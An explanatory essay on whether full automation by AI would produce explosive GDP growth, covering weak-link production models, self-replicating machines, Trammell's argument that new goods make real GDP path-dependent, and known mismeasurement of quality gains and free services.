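| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.7% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +14% | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, perfectly automating everything a person could do remotely with a computer would make the economy less than a fifth larger, and the gain would occur only once.

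That result assumes nothing else changes, so the people the machines replace do no other work. Their labour was worth a third of GDP. If they moved into the remaining two-thirds of the economy and expanded it in proportion, that part would grow by half, and the total gain would be about 78% (1.5 × 1.19 = 1.78).

The choice of σ matters even more. The evidence on its value comes mostly from studies of how readily firms substitute capital for labour. These studies estimate that elasticity at about 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. But all of those studies describe economies in which machines could do only some of the work.

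In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation also speeds up research, which speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, income never becomes infinite, and growth in output per worker eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people themselves get better at their work.

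The history behind these simulations relies on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines had taken over since 1950. They estimate that machines in American business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

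Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two camps to weak links. The camps also disagree about when automation will happen. In another version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor discusses that version in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) and predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

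### Real bottlenecks and weighting effects

A weak link in production and a falling spending share can both keep measured growth low. Economists often describe the two with the same equation, but these mechanisms have very different implications for what an economy can produce.

Suppose a clinic needs one scan reading and one hour of nursing for each patient. If it can read a hundred times as many scans but has only 20% more nursing hours, it treats 20% more patients. Nursing is a real bottleneck here, and no choice of prices changes the 20%, because the extra scan readings are useless without nurses. In the computing example, people did get a hundred times as much computing, and slow growth in care only lowered the average without limiting that gain. The 8% figure is an artefact of weighting, in the sense that another defensible index gives 27%.

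Recalculating growth with different price weights can often show whether low growth comes from limited quantities or from the choice of weights. If growth stays low at any reasonable prices, something is limiting the quantities themselves. If it ranges from 8% to 48%, the quantities have already jumped, and the estimates differ because they average them differently. The falling income share of computers doesn't distinguish the two cases by itself, because it could come from weak links in production or from customers who already have plenty of computing.

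Jones uses travel as an example of a real bottleneck. AI could replace every driver, but adding self-driving cars would not get anyone across town faster, and the congestion might slow everyone down. A thousandfold improvement in travel would require a new kind of vehicle.

Weighting effects have some meaning because they reflect what people want more of. But a forecast of low measured growth based on these effects is no reason to doubt that productive capacity will jump.

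### Machines that build machines

If machines can do every task, including building more machines, the supply of human labour doesn't limit any of them. The same machines can make computers one year and provide care the next, so the output of every good and service can grow as fast as the number of machines. If every output grows by 30%, real GDP also grows by 30%, whatever price weights are used.

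The growth model for this case is very simple. Suppose an economy has *K* machines, and each can build *A* new machines a year or make other goods of equal value. Total output is *AK*. If people save a fraction *s* of output and invest it, they build *sAK* machines, so the number of machines and the economy's output both grow at the rate

*g* = *sAK* / *K* = *sA*

If a fraction *d* of machines wears out each year, growth is *sA* − *d*. With *A* = 0.5, a saving rate *s* of 60% and no wear, the economy grows by 30% a year without any new inventions. If inventions raise *A*, the growth rate itself rises. Trammell and Korinek contrast this with today's economy, where human labour is a bottleneck, so adding machines cannot sustain growth without better technology.

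Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware costing about $15,000 can perform as much computation as a human brain. If software used that hardware as efficiently as the brain does, output in their model with digital workers would grow more than 30% a year at a saving rate of about 20%, which is ordinary by Western standards. Holding technology and hardware prices constant makes the growth estimate cautious, but assuming such efficient software is very optimistic.

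Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year if they have enough food, and Trammell treats that rate as a lower limit on how fast machines could eventually reproduce. The figure seems generous, since a newly hatched octopus has yet to do nearly all of its growing.

In both the simple model and the one with digital workers, output is a single good that people can consume or turn into machines at a fixed rate. With many goods, the argument depends on homothetic preferences, meaning that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Otherwise, as Trammell points out, spending could shift towards goods whose machines multiply more slowly or more quickly, which would lower or raise growth. New goods can have the same effect.

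Full automation also leaves some things in fixed supply. Trammell's examples include natural resources, historical artefacts, fast transport routes and the human touch. He estimates a chance of about one in three that something like these permanently limits GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

How tight that limit would be depends again on the elasticity of substitution. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which land earns 5% of income and the elasticity is one. Growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by land's share, or twenty times the rate of progress. In today's economy the divisor is labour's share, about two-thirds, so progress that supports 2% growth now would support about 27% after full automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, with an elasticity of 0.3, keeping 3% of tasks for people eventually brings growth almost to a halt. Most of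 the difference between these results comes from the elasticity.

### When output is mostly investment

The one-good assumption matters a great deal to households. Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which machines can build machines unaided but still need human workers to make consumer goods. The number of machines grows at the rate *sA*, where *s* is now the fraction of machines that build other machines. Consumption is

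*C* = ((1−*s*)*K*)^α *L*^(1−α)

where *L* is a fixed number of workers and α is the share of income that goes to machines in the consumer industries. The table takes *A* = 0.5 and α = 1/3, ignores wear, and calculates GDP growth with the share formula.

| | 60% of machines build machines | 95% of machines build machines |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the number of machines | 30% | 47.5% |
| Growth in consumption | 9% | 14% |
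| Investment as a share of spending | 33% | 86% |
| GDP growth | 16% | 43% |

The second economy does far better by GDP, but moving from the first column to the second would immediately halve consumption, because only an eighth as many machines would serve consumers. Consumption would then grow faster, but it would still take about sixteen years to catch up with its previous path.

Theorists can avoid this problem by defining GDP differently. Trammell defines real GDP as the consumption people could have if they saved nothing. The first economy grows 9% a year by that definition and 16% by national accounts, which include the new machines themselves.

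The table assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between machines and workers in the consumer industries. If the elasticity is lower, human labour still limits production, and consumption grows only as fast as technology makes workers more productive. The Baumol effect then returns in another form. With a fixed fraction of machines building other machines, machines become so cheap relative to consumer goods that investment's share of spending shrinks towards zero. Measured GDP growth falls towards the slow growth rate of consumption, even though the number of machines keeps growing by 30% a year.

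## New goods and the dependence of GDP on the path taken

If machines build machines and output of every good grows at the same rate, GDP grows at that rate too. This result assumes a fixed list of goods and homothetic preferences. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that without those assumptions, real GDP depends on both what an economy produces and the order in which changes happened. A new good that makes everyone better off can then lower measured growth, and production could speed up enormously while GDP growth barely changes.

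### When the order of events doesn't matter

Preferences are homothetic if a person who prefers one basket of goods to another would also prefer ten times the first basket to ten times the second. That is why people with such tastes keep the same spending proportions at any income. Economists can describe their well-being with a function *U* that doubles whenever all quantities double. (The doubling is only a way of ranking baskets, and nobody has to feel twice as happy.)

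If everyone has the same homothetic preferences, growth in chained real consumption equals growth in *U*. Trammell's derivation starts from the share-weighted growth formula, in which each good's weight is its price times its quantity, divided by total spending. Since prices are proportional to marginal values when people spend sensibly, marginal values (*U*₁ for the first good) can replace prices in the weights:

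*w*₁ = *U*₁*x*₁ / (*U*₁*x*₁ + *U*₂*x*₂ + …)

The denominator is equal to *U*. To see why, raise every quantity by 1%. By assumption *U* rises by 1%, but adding up the effects of the separate goods gives a rise of 1% of (*U*₁*x*₁ + *U*₂*x*₂ + …), so the two must be the same. The growth rate of the first good is d*x*₁/*x*₁, so the growth formula becomes

*g* = (*U*₁ d*x*₁ + *U*₂ d*x*₂ + …) / *U* = d*U* / *U*

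*U* depends only on what people consume now, so the path they took to it doesn't matter. Suppose everyone always spends half their money on each of two goods, so that *U* = √(*x*₁*x*₂). Doubling the first good raises *U* by 41%, and doubling the second raises it by another 41%, so real consumption doubles whichever good grows first.

### Why real preferences break the rule

Samuelson and Swamy (1974), in *Invariant Economic Index Numbers and Canonical Duality*, showed that a continuously chained index doesn't depend on the path if preferences are homothetic, meaning that at given prices people spend the same share of their budget on each good however rich they are. They also warned readers not to be charmed by this result. Hillinger (2002), in *A General Theory of Price and Quantity Aggregation and Welfare Measurement*, quotes them as calling homothetic tastes a "Santa Claus hypothesis" that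 experience had shown to be quite unrealistic. For example, a starving person spends nearly everything on food, while a billionaire spends a tiny share of their budget on it.

Preferences also have to be the same for everyone. Suppose one group buys only wine and another buys only bread. The wine drinkers have 80% of all income in the first year and 20% in the second. The output of each good rises by 10% once, in one of the two years.

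| | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine grows first, then bread | 8% | 8% | 16.6% |
| Bread grows first, then wine | 2% | 2% | 4.0% |

Both histories end with 10% more wine and 10% more bread. Measured growth is four times as high in the first history because output of each good grew when its buyers were rich and its share of spending was large.

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described an alternative United States that matches the real one atom for atom in 1950 and again in 2025, but in which the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Unless preferences are homothetic, identical across people and stable over time, he said, any growth figure could result from some ordering of events between the two dates, even with perfect data. He concluded that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, thought this was partly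 a matter of words, because physicists call work a quantity even though the work done in moving an object can depend on the route it takes. Ho is right about the word, but the comparison also supports Trammell, because the work done on an object is not a measure of where it is now.

Hillinger argues that the Törnqvist index handles non-homothetic preferences better than the Fisher index. But he derives it as an approximation to the same continuously chained index, so it also depends on the path taken.

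There is some evidence that departures from homothetic preferences matter in practice. Baqaee and Ariel Burstein studied the long-run shift of spending between sectors and found that, if rising incomes caused the shift, it mattered about twice as much for welfare as standard measures of the Baumol effect imply.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example begins with an economy that produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once quartets are established, their number grows by 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction in a day from eating apples or hearing the same violin performance, so each good adds to well-being up to a ceiling.

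One function from the family he uses is *u*(*c*) = *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the quantity of a good. The first unit adds 0.5 to well-being, and no quantity adds more than 1. Total well-being is the sum over both goods. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, show that such preferences are not homothetic by comparing small baskets with large ones. With this function, a tenth of a unit of each good gives 0.18, less than the 0.5 from one unit of food alone. If both baskets become 100 times larger, the mixed basket is better, giving 1.82 compared with 0.99 for the food.

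The table compares a world with quartets to one without them. Both have the same amount of food every year. In year 0, each has one unit of food, and the first world has just gone from zero units of quartets to one.

| | Year 0 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, in both worlds | 1 | 11.5 | 131.5 |
| Quartets | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Food's share of spending, with quartets | 50% | 24% | 4% |
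| GDP growth, with quartets | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| GDP growth, without | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Real GDP, with quartets | 3.5 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Real GDP, without | 1 | 11.5 | 131.5 |
| Well-being, with quartets | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.72 |
| Well-being, without | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Growth falls towards 1% because food becomes so plentiful that another unit is worth almost nothing. Its price collapses relative to that of a concert, and spending moves to concerts, whose output grows slowly. After a century, the world without quartets has about five times the real GDP of the world with them, but a little over half the well-being.

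The world with quartets starts ahead. Their arrival counts as growth and multiplies GDP by 3.5, assuming they first appear at a price so high that nobody buys any, so the index captures the whole gain. At a lower starting price, the index would miss some of the surplus. The food-only world takes about 53 years to catch up. Trammell's claim that the invention lowers GDP is therefore about the long run, and a useful new good can easily raise GDP over a decade or two.

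Suppose that quartets gradually disappear after year 100 while the amount of food stays the same. Real GDP can only fall, because one good is shrinking and nothing is growing. A continuously chained index drops from 25.5 to about 0.08. People now have 131.5 units of food and nothing else, exactly what they would have had if nobody had invented the quartet, but in that case real GDP would be 131.5.

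A national accountant could fairly respond to the slowdown example that GDP measures production, not well-being, since the output of quartets does grow slowly. That answer doesn't work for the detour example, where the same production gives two GDP figures more than a thousandfold apart. Few goods vanish like this, but the example proves that chained real GDP doesn't measure what an economy produces at a given time.

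More accurate price indices wouldn't solve the problem either. In an earlier talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagined a medieval society whose only consumer good is the horse. More horses are better, but he doubts that any number of them would make an ordinary person there as well off as a middle-class American today. If consumption doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, it can grow without limit, yet life would remain worse than it is at today's finite level of consumption.

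Measuring inflation better, which economists often assume is the fix, may not solve the problem. In the talk, Trammell considers William Nordhaus's method for valuing a new product, which is to find the income that would make people equally happy without it. For the horse society there may be no such income, because even infinite money wouldn't be enough if it could buy only horses. Trammell's argument depends on the new good being different in kind. A loaf of bread twice as big as the old one wouldn't raise the limit on how happy money could make people, since anyone could already have bought two loaves.

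### Full automation followed by slow growth

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, applied the idea to AI with an example that has just two goods. Well-being is

*U* = ln *x*₁ + *x*₂

so each extra unit of the first good is worth less than the one before, while each unit of the second is always worth 1. All growth rates in this example compound continuously, which means that 100% growth multiplies a quantity by about 2.7 in a year.

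Initially, only the first good exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. When people have one unit each, a breakthrough fully automates its production and also makes the second good possible. Both goods cost the same to make, and productivity in both grows by 30% a year for fourteen years. People keep buying one unit of the first good, because another would be worth less to them than a unit of the second, and they spend everything else on the second good. By year 14 the economy makes about 67 units per person, of which 66 are the second good. Measured growth is 30% a year throughout the fourteen years.

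After year 14, productivity stops improving for the second good but grows by 100% a year for the first. The first good's price halves each time its quantity doubles, so its share of spending stays at one sixty-seventh. GDP therefore grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation.

| | With the second good | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth before the breakthrough | 2% | 2% |
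| GDP growth in years 0–14 | 30% | 30% |
| GDP growth after year 14 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Well-being in year 14 | 66 | 4 |
| Yearly gain in well-being after year 14 | 1 | 1 |

After year 14, people in both worlds gain the same amount each year from the same improvement in the same good, but measured growth is 100% in one world and 1.5% in the other.

Trammell set the second good's starting price just high enough that nobody wants it at first, so its appearance brings no immediate benefit. The usual complaint about new goods, that statisticians miss the benefit when a product first appears, therefore doesn't apply here.

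The example depends heavily on the second good's productivity ceasing to grow, and it gives no reason why this would happen. It shows that full automation and slow GDP growth are compatible, but it is little evidence of how likely that combination is. GDP growth also depends on how the first good's benefits increase with its output. If the first good's productivity grew faster and faster, GDP growth would keep rising too, at one sixty-seventh of the speed. If the first good's benefits had a ceiling, GDP growth could instead fall to zero, however fast output of that good grew.

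### Goods that each become free

In another of Trammell's examples, no good stays scarce. There is an infinite sequence of possible goods, and each can add to well-being only up to the same limit. Productivity in each good grows ever faster until, on a date that differs between goods, people can have unlimited amounts of it for free. By then they have moved their spending to goods later in the sequence.

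He compares this to books. Anyone can open *The Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, so in that sense its output has already exploded. But people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

If a good will become free in *i* units of time, one worker can make 1/*i* units of it, and people buy −ln *i* units. Its weight in spending is proportional to −4*i* ln *i*, and its quantity grows at the rate −1/(*i* ln *i*). Multiplying these gives 4 for every good that people pay for, so total growth is 400% per unit of time, forever. The unit is arbitrary. If it is a century, GDP grows by 4% a year. The table groups goods by the year in which they will become free.

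| Years until free | Group's share of spending | Growth in quantity per year | Contribution to GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.38% | 10.5% | 0.04 points |
| 50 | 1.39% | 2.9% | 0.04 points |
| 37 | 1.47% | 2.7% | 0.04 points |
| 10 | 0.92% | 4.3% | 0.04 points |
| 1 | 0.18% | 22% | 0.04 points |

People buy a hundred such groups at any time, which adds up to 4%. A good's share of spending rises as the good becomes affordable, peaks 37 years before it becomes free, and then falls to zero just as its output grows very rapidly.

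Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since birth rates fell. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, reaches a similar result independently of any forecast about AI. In his model, a constant number of new goods appear each year, and their prices and quantities change as they age. GDP grows steadily, although neither the number of goods nor the output of any single good grows exponentially.

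If modern growth works this way, one popular argument for explosive growth is weaker. Output growth sped up over most of human history, and forecasters sometimes expect full automation to restore that pattern. Trammell points out that for most of that history people were producing more of essentially one thing, the food and clothing that kept a growing population alive, and had no new goods to move their spending to. Modern growth comes much more from new kinds of goods, so automation alone wouldn't necessarily make growth accelerate again.

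### Why GDP has been a good guide so far

These examples seem to clash with everyday experience, since countries with high GDP are usually better places to live. Trammell agrees that GDP tracks prosperity well between countries at a given time, and within a country over a few years or over decades or centuries. But he argues that we can't infer from this whether GDP tracks prosperity across different possible futures.

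He illustrates this with a series of goods, each growing more slowly than the last. Food grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on. Spending eventually moves to the slowest good, so GDP in a world that invents *n* goods ends up growing at (5/*n*)% a year. Each additional invention therefore makes people better off but lowers GDP in the long run.

The three familiar correlations would still hold in this world. A richer country could afford more of every good available that year. If bad weather cut all output by 10% every other year, GDP would be higher and people would live better in the good years. Over centuries, people would get more of the old goods as well as new ones, so GDP and prosperity would both rise. But learning in advance that GDP will grow faster between now and 2046 would be bad news, even though an economist who had only the historical record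 would conclude that faster growth is better.

History contains only one sequence of inventions, so the record can't settle how GDP would behave under others. Trammell describes the long-run correlation as a brute empirical fact that depends on how quickly productivity has grown in new goods compared with old ones. AI could change that relationship or leave it roughly as it is, and his examples give no estimate of how likely a change is.

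### Whether this is just the Baumol effect

Jess Riedel, a commenter on Trammell's 2025 post, argued that the example restated the Baumol effect. Riedel changed the two-good model so that both goods are available from the start, with productivity in the second growing more slowly. While the first good is scarce, people ignore the second. Once they have enough of the first, they switch to the second, and growth falls towards the slower rate. Growth slows because of the shape of people's preferences, not because anyone has just invented or automated something, and a one-time jump in productivity wouldn't prevent it.

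Trammell agreed that the mechanism is basically Baumol's but replied that it could have a different cause. Economists who cite the Baumol effect as a reason to doubt explosive growth usually point to work that only humans can do, such as handicrafts. Optimists answer that full automation leaves no such work. In Trammell's example, machines can make everything, and growth still slows because the technology that automated the old goods also introduced a new one.

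Riedel found this an odd use of the word "automation", which normally means making more of something people could already produce at least in small amounts. It is hard to think of a product that would be impossible without full automation, however long people had to develop it. Riedel's only suggestion was human paintings of an otherwise fully automated economy. Trammell changed the title of his post to mention new goods.

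They also disagreed about timing. Riedel thought slow growth after automation would require a coincidence, with people tiring of old goods just as machines took over. If he is right, past growth is a reasonable guide to what automation will do. Trammell replied that no coincidence was needed, because AI advanced enough to automate everything would probably change which products people invent as well as how fast they make them. An economy growing by 30% a year also soon becomes hundreds of times larger, so people's tastes could easily change along the way.

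Riedel is right about the mechanism, and calling it new would be misleading. But Trammell's point about full automation holds even if machines eventually do every job, which is the usual reply to Baumol.

### Buyers who always want more

Riedel also objects that growth would stay slow only if preferences were strange. Some people, or AI systems that control resources, may want to explore other galaxies or build a "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. Unless they devote nearly all their effort to goals with a ceiling, Riedel expects full automation to bring rapid GDP growth until physical limits such as the speed of light slow it.

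This objection is stronger than the first, because buyers with unlimited wants always want more. If they spend all their income on energy and matter, those goods keep the same share of total spending however cheap they become. Suppose such buyers account for 10% of spending and the quantity they buy doubles every year. By the simple share formula, they add 10 percentage points to GDP growth even if nothing else grows. At 1% of spending they would add only one point, so a few such buyers wouldn't be enough to raise GDP growth much. But they would have a strong reason to save and invest, and their share of income could grow over time.

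In the original post, Trammell guessed that each person's benefit from the goods available today has a ceiling, and that new goods can raise it and have done so many times before. This is plausible for most consumers, but it doesn't account for a minority whose wants have no ceiling and whose wealth keeps growing.

### Whether new goods grow more slowly

In Trammell's examples, GDP growth slows only if spending moves towards goods whose output grows slowly. But the output of some new goods grows quickly. Semiconductor output, for example, has grown much faster than the number of musical performances, which are far older.

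Trammell offers two reasons why a greater variety of goods might still slow growth. First, research gets spread more thinly. If a fixed number of researchers can raise productivity in one good by 5% a year, and nothing they learn about one good helps with another, then dividing them equally among *n* goods raises productivity in each by only (5/*n*)% a year. Some standard growth models use this mechanism to explain why growth hasn't sped up even though the number of researchers has risen greatly. Second, producers often improve through practice, and they may learn slowly at first because they make a new good in small quantities while it is expensive.

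The best historical evidence on how demand for a good changes as the good ages comes from Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), which examines American cotton cloth, steel and cars. Bessen estimated the price elasticity of demand for each, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
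| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

When the price elasticity of demand for a good is above one, a lower price raises total spending on it, because purchases rise by a larger percentage than the price falls. When the elasticity is below one, a lower price reduces spending. In 1810 a 1% fall in the price of cotton cloth raised spending on it by about 1.1%, but by 1995 the same percentage fall reduced spending by almost 1%.

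Bessen's explanation is that people have many uses for a good and value them differently. Someone might pay a great deal for a first set of clothes but buy cloth curtains only if they are cheap. While the price is high, each cut makes many new uses worthwhile. Eventually people have cloth for nearly everything they want, and further cuts do little to increase how much they buy.

These figures support the rise and fall in Trammell's model, though less directly than he suggests. Trammell cites Bessen for how goods' shares of GDP have changed, but Bessen tracked jobs and demand. The elasticities are also rough estimates for three manufacturing industries. A good's share of GDP also depends on all other spending, so a growing market for cloth doesn't by itself prove that cloth's share was rising. In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said he had no numbers for the typical shape of the rise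 and fall.

Bessen's history is evidence against the idea that new goods grow more slowly. Output per worker in cotton textiles and steel grew by about 3% a year for much of the nineteenth century, compared with 2.3 to 2.6% in the far older products of corn, oats and wheat. Americans consumed a hundred times as much cotton cloth at the end of the century as at the start, while productivity in making it rose nearly thirtyfold. Growth took off in textiles after the power loom, in steel after the Bessemer process, and in cars after Henry Ford's assembly line, and demand was most responsive to price in those years.

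There is fairly good evidence that spending moves away from goods as they become abundant, but only weak evidence that it moves to goods whose output grows slowly. If AI's new products follow the path of cotton or cars, they could raise measured growth for decades.

### Trammell's own expectations

Trammell doesn't use his argument to predict slow growth. He told Epoch AI that GDP growth ten times today's rate is more likely than not within the next five decades. He thought it would be "pretty weird" if new goods held growth near its current rate indefinitely, but less strange if measured growth stayed modest for a while as the world began to look very different.

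In the 2025 exchange, Trammell also said he would be surprised if the effect of new goods alone outweighed that of faster production. New goods could just as well add to growth if machines are especially good at making them.

Besides the argument from self-replicating machines, Trammell gives weight to a simpler one about speed. If machines can do everything people do a hundred times faster, they could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten, including all the new products those years would have brought. His model, in which each good becomes free at some date, supports this. If every good became free a hundred times sooner, measured growth would be a hundred times higher, and changes in spending shares wouldn't prevent it.

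He sees two gaps in the argument. Some research may require steps to happen one after another, so more machines couldn't speed it up by the full amount. Machines might also change the direction of economic history as well as its pace, for instance by inventing new goods faster than they improve existing ones. In addition, growth would rise a hundredfold only if today's rate would otherwise have lasted a thousand years.

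Even if new goods did hold down GDP growth, Trammell thinks it would be absurd to say that a bottleneck had kept AI from having radical effects. Output of everything people make today could be growing explosively while new products also appeared. A government could then raise measured growth by banning the new products, but this would leave everyone worse off.

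## Quality gains and free services that GDP misses

GDP would depend on the order of events even if statisticians had perfect data. Other errors arise because statisticians lack data, mainly on how much products have improved and what people would pay for things they get free. Economists have estimated the size of many of these errors, usually in percentage points of annual growth.

Real GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, so even a large error in measuring the price of a product with a small share has little effect on the total. For example, if a product accounts for 1% of spending and its quality-adjusted price falls by 10% a year, statisticians who record the price as flat understate real GDP growth by only about 0.1 percentage points.

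### Pricing a product that has changed

The basic method is to match models. A price collector records what a particular laptop costs in January and prices the same laptop again in February. Since the laptop hasn't changed, any difference is a true price change.

This works until the shop stops selling that laptop. Suppose its replacement has twice the memory and the same $1,000 price. Statisticians can treat the two as equivalent and record no price change, which ignores the extra memory. They can also leave both out and assume that the price moved in line with laptops still on sale, or estimate what the extra memory is worth and count that value as a price cut.

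Statisticians usually make that estimate with a hedonic regression, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics. They collect the prices and characteristics of many laptops in both periods and fit an equation such as

ln(price) = *a* + *b* ln(memory) + *c* ln(speed) + *d* × (1 if sold in the second period, otherwise 0)

Here *b* and *c* measure how much more buyers pay for memory and speed, and *d* measures how the price of a laptop with given memory and speed has changed. If doubling the memory typically adds 20% to the price, the new laptop would have cost $1,200 in the old period. It now costs $1,000, so its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 17%, and 100 of the new laptops count as 120 of the old ones in real output.

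The result depends on which characteristics go into the equation. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found that the official American method for computers relied mainly on technical features such as processor speed. Between 2000 and 2013, a microprocessor price index based on how well chips performed users' tasks fell more than 20 points a year faster than one based on technical features. Official statistics also implied, implausibly, that business computers of a given price stopped improving after 2010.

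The second option, assuming that a vanished product's price moved like those of the survivors, is also biased. Products often vanish because something much better has replaced them, so the method misses some of the largest improvements. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, estimates the missing growth at about half a percentage point a year between 1983 and 2013. The estimate uses the market shares of new and surviving American businesses. If customers keep moving to the newcomers, the newcomers are probably offering better value than official prices reflect.

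### Light and mobile phones

*Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1994) avoids the problem of changing products by pricing what people want from them, in this case light. The economist William Nordhaus experimented with wood fires, oil lamps and light meters, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Sixty hours of gathering and chopping wood would produce 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which a modern bulb gives off in about an hour.

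Conventional price indices tracked the prices of candles, lamps and fuel, and largely missed how much more light each new technology gave for the money. Nordhaus found that they had overstated growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800, or roughly 3.5 to 4 percentage points a year.

The error matters much less for GDP because light is a small part of spending. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent a steady 0.72% of GDP on light for 300 years. At that share, correcting the price of light would add about 0.03 percentage points a year to growth.

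British data suggest that light's share of GDP was once larger. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, light in the United Kingdom cost less than 1/3,000 as much in 2000 as in 1800, and each person used 6,500 times as much of it. Spending on light per person therefore roughly doubled while GDP per person rose fifteenfold, so light's share of GDP fell to about a seventh of what it had been. If the share ended at 0.72%, it began at around 5%, and the correction in 1800 would have been nearly 0.2 percentage points.

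Mobile phones pose a different problem because they were a new product. In theory, statisticians should treat a new good as if it had always existed at a price just high enough that nobody bought it (its reservation price), so that its arrival counts as a price cut. Suppose nobody would pay $100 a month for a mobile contract, 50 million people buy one at $50, and demand follows a straight line between those points. The average buyer would have paid up to $75, so consumer surplus is $25 each, or $1.25 billion a month. A price index that first includes mobile phones at $50 misses all of this surplus.

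American mobile service began in 1983, and about 42 million phones were in use by the end of 1996, but the consumer price index left them out until 1998. The official index of telecommunications prices rose by 1.02% a year from 1988 to 1996. In *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI*, Hausman (1999) estimated that it would have fallen by 1.28% a year with mobile phones included, a bias of about 2.3 points. That figure comes from the working paper, and the published version has a lower range of 0.8 to 1.9 points. If telecommunications made up 2% of spending, even the higher figure would reduce measured growth by less than 0.05 points.

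### The Boskin Commission

In 1996, a commission of economists chaired by Michael Boskin made the best-known attempt to add up such errors. Its report to the US Senate concluded that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. Byrne and colleagues cite its estimate that missed quality improvements in new goods accounted for at least 0.5 points of this. Video recorders and mobile phones, for example, entered the index about a decade after they went on sale, by which time their prices had fallen by about 80%.

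Only part of the 1.1 points applies to GDP. Some of it came from substitution bias, which chain-weighting largely removes from real GDP. Consumer spending is also about two-thirds of American GDP, so missing 0.5 points of quality improvement in consumer goods lowers measured GDP growth by about a third of a point.

The estimate is also old. Statisticians adopted many of the commission's recommendations before 2004, as Syverson (2016) notes in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*.

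### What people would accept to give up a free service

A free service's share of spending is zero, so real GDP stays the same however fast its use grows. This is correct for small changes, because people use a free service until another minute of it is worth no more to them than the time it takes. But real GDP also leaves out the large benefit people get when the service first appears.

Many free services are paid for by advertising, which the national accounts treat as a business cost to the advertisers, like a baker's flour. Some economists have proposed counting the services as household consumption, valued at what they cost to provide. Byrne and colleagues report that this would raise the level of American GDP by about 0.5%, including print and broadcast media, and add less than 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

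GDP can even fall when a free product replaces a paid one, though consumers are better off. Suppose people used to buy a $200 camera and a $200 phone, and now buy a $200 phone that also takes photographs. They have everything they had before and an extra $200, but spending on these goods has halved. Real GDP falls unless statisticians count the built-in camera as a quality improvement. The United States began making hedonic (quality) adjustments for smartphones only in 2018.

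*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP. It estimates those benefits by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a good.

In the main experiment, 2,885 American Facebook users chose between keeping Facebook for a month and giving it up for a payment of $1 to $1,000. To encourage honest answers, the researchers acted on the choices of one in 200 participants and checked that those they paid stayed off the site. The median user wanted about $42 a month to give up Facebook, or $506 a year.

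A 2023 draft converts this into growth in two ways. The first adds $506 for each of 202 million American users to GDP in 2017, a total of $102 billion. Real growth since 2003, the year before Facebook's launch, rises from 28.82% to 29.50%, which is 0.05 points a year. The second treats Facebook's arrival as a fall from its reservation price and gives 0.11 points a year. (Both figures are simple averages over fourteen years. As compound rates, they are about 0.04 and 0.09.)

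The second method is fragile because nobody can observe a reservation price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it at $2,152 a year by extending the demand line to the point where nobody would keep Facebook. Doubling the median valuation, a rule from Hausman's study of a breakfast cereal, gives $780, which would add only about 0.01 percentage points to annual growth. Including the most extreme offers gives $8,126, which would add 0.37 percentage points.

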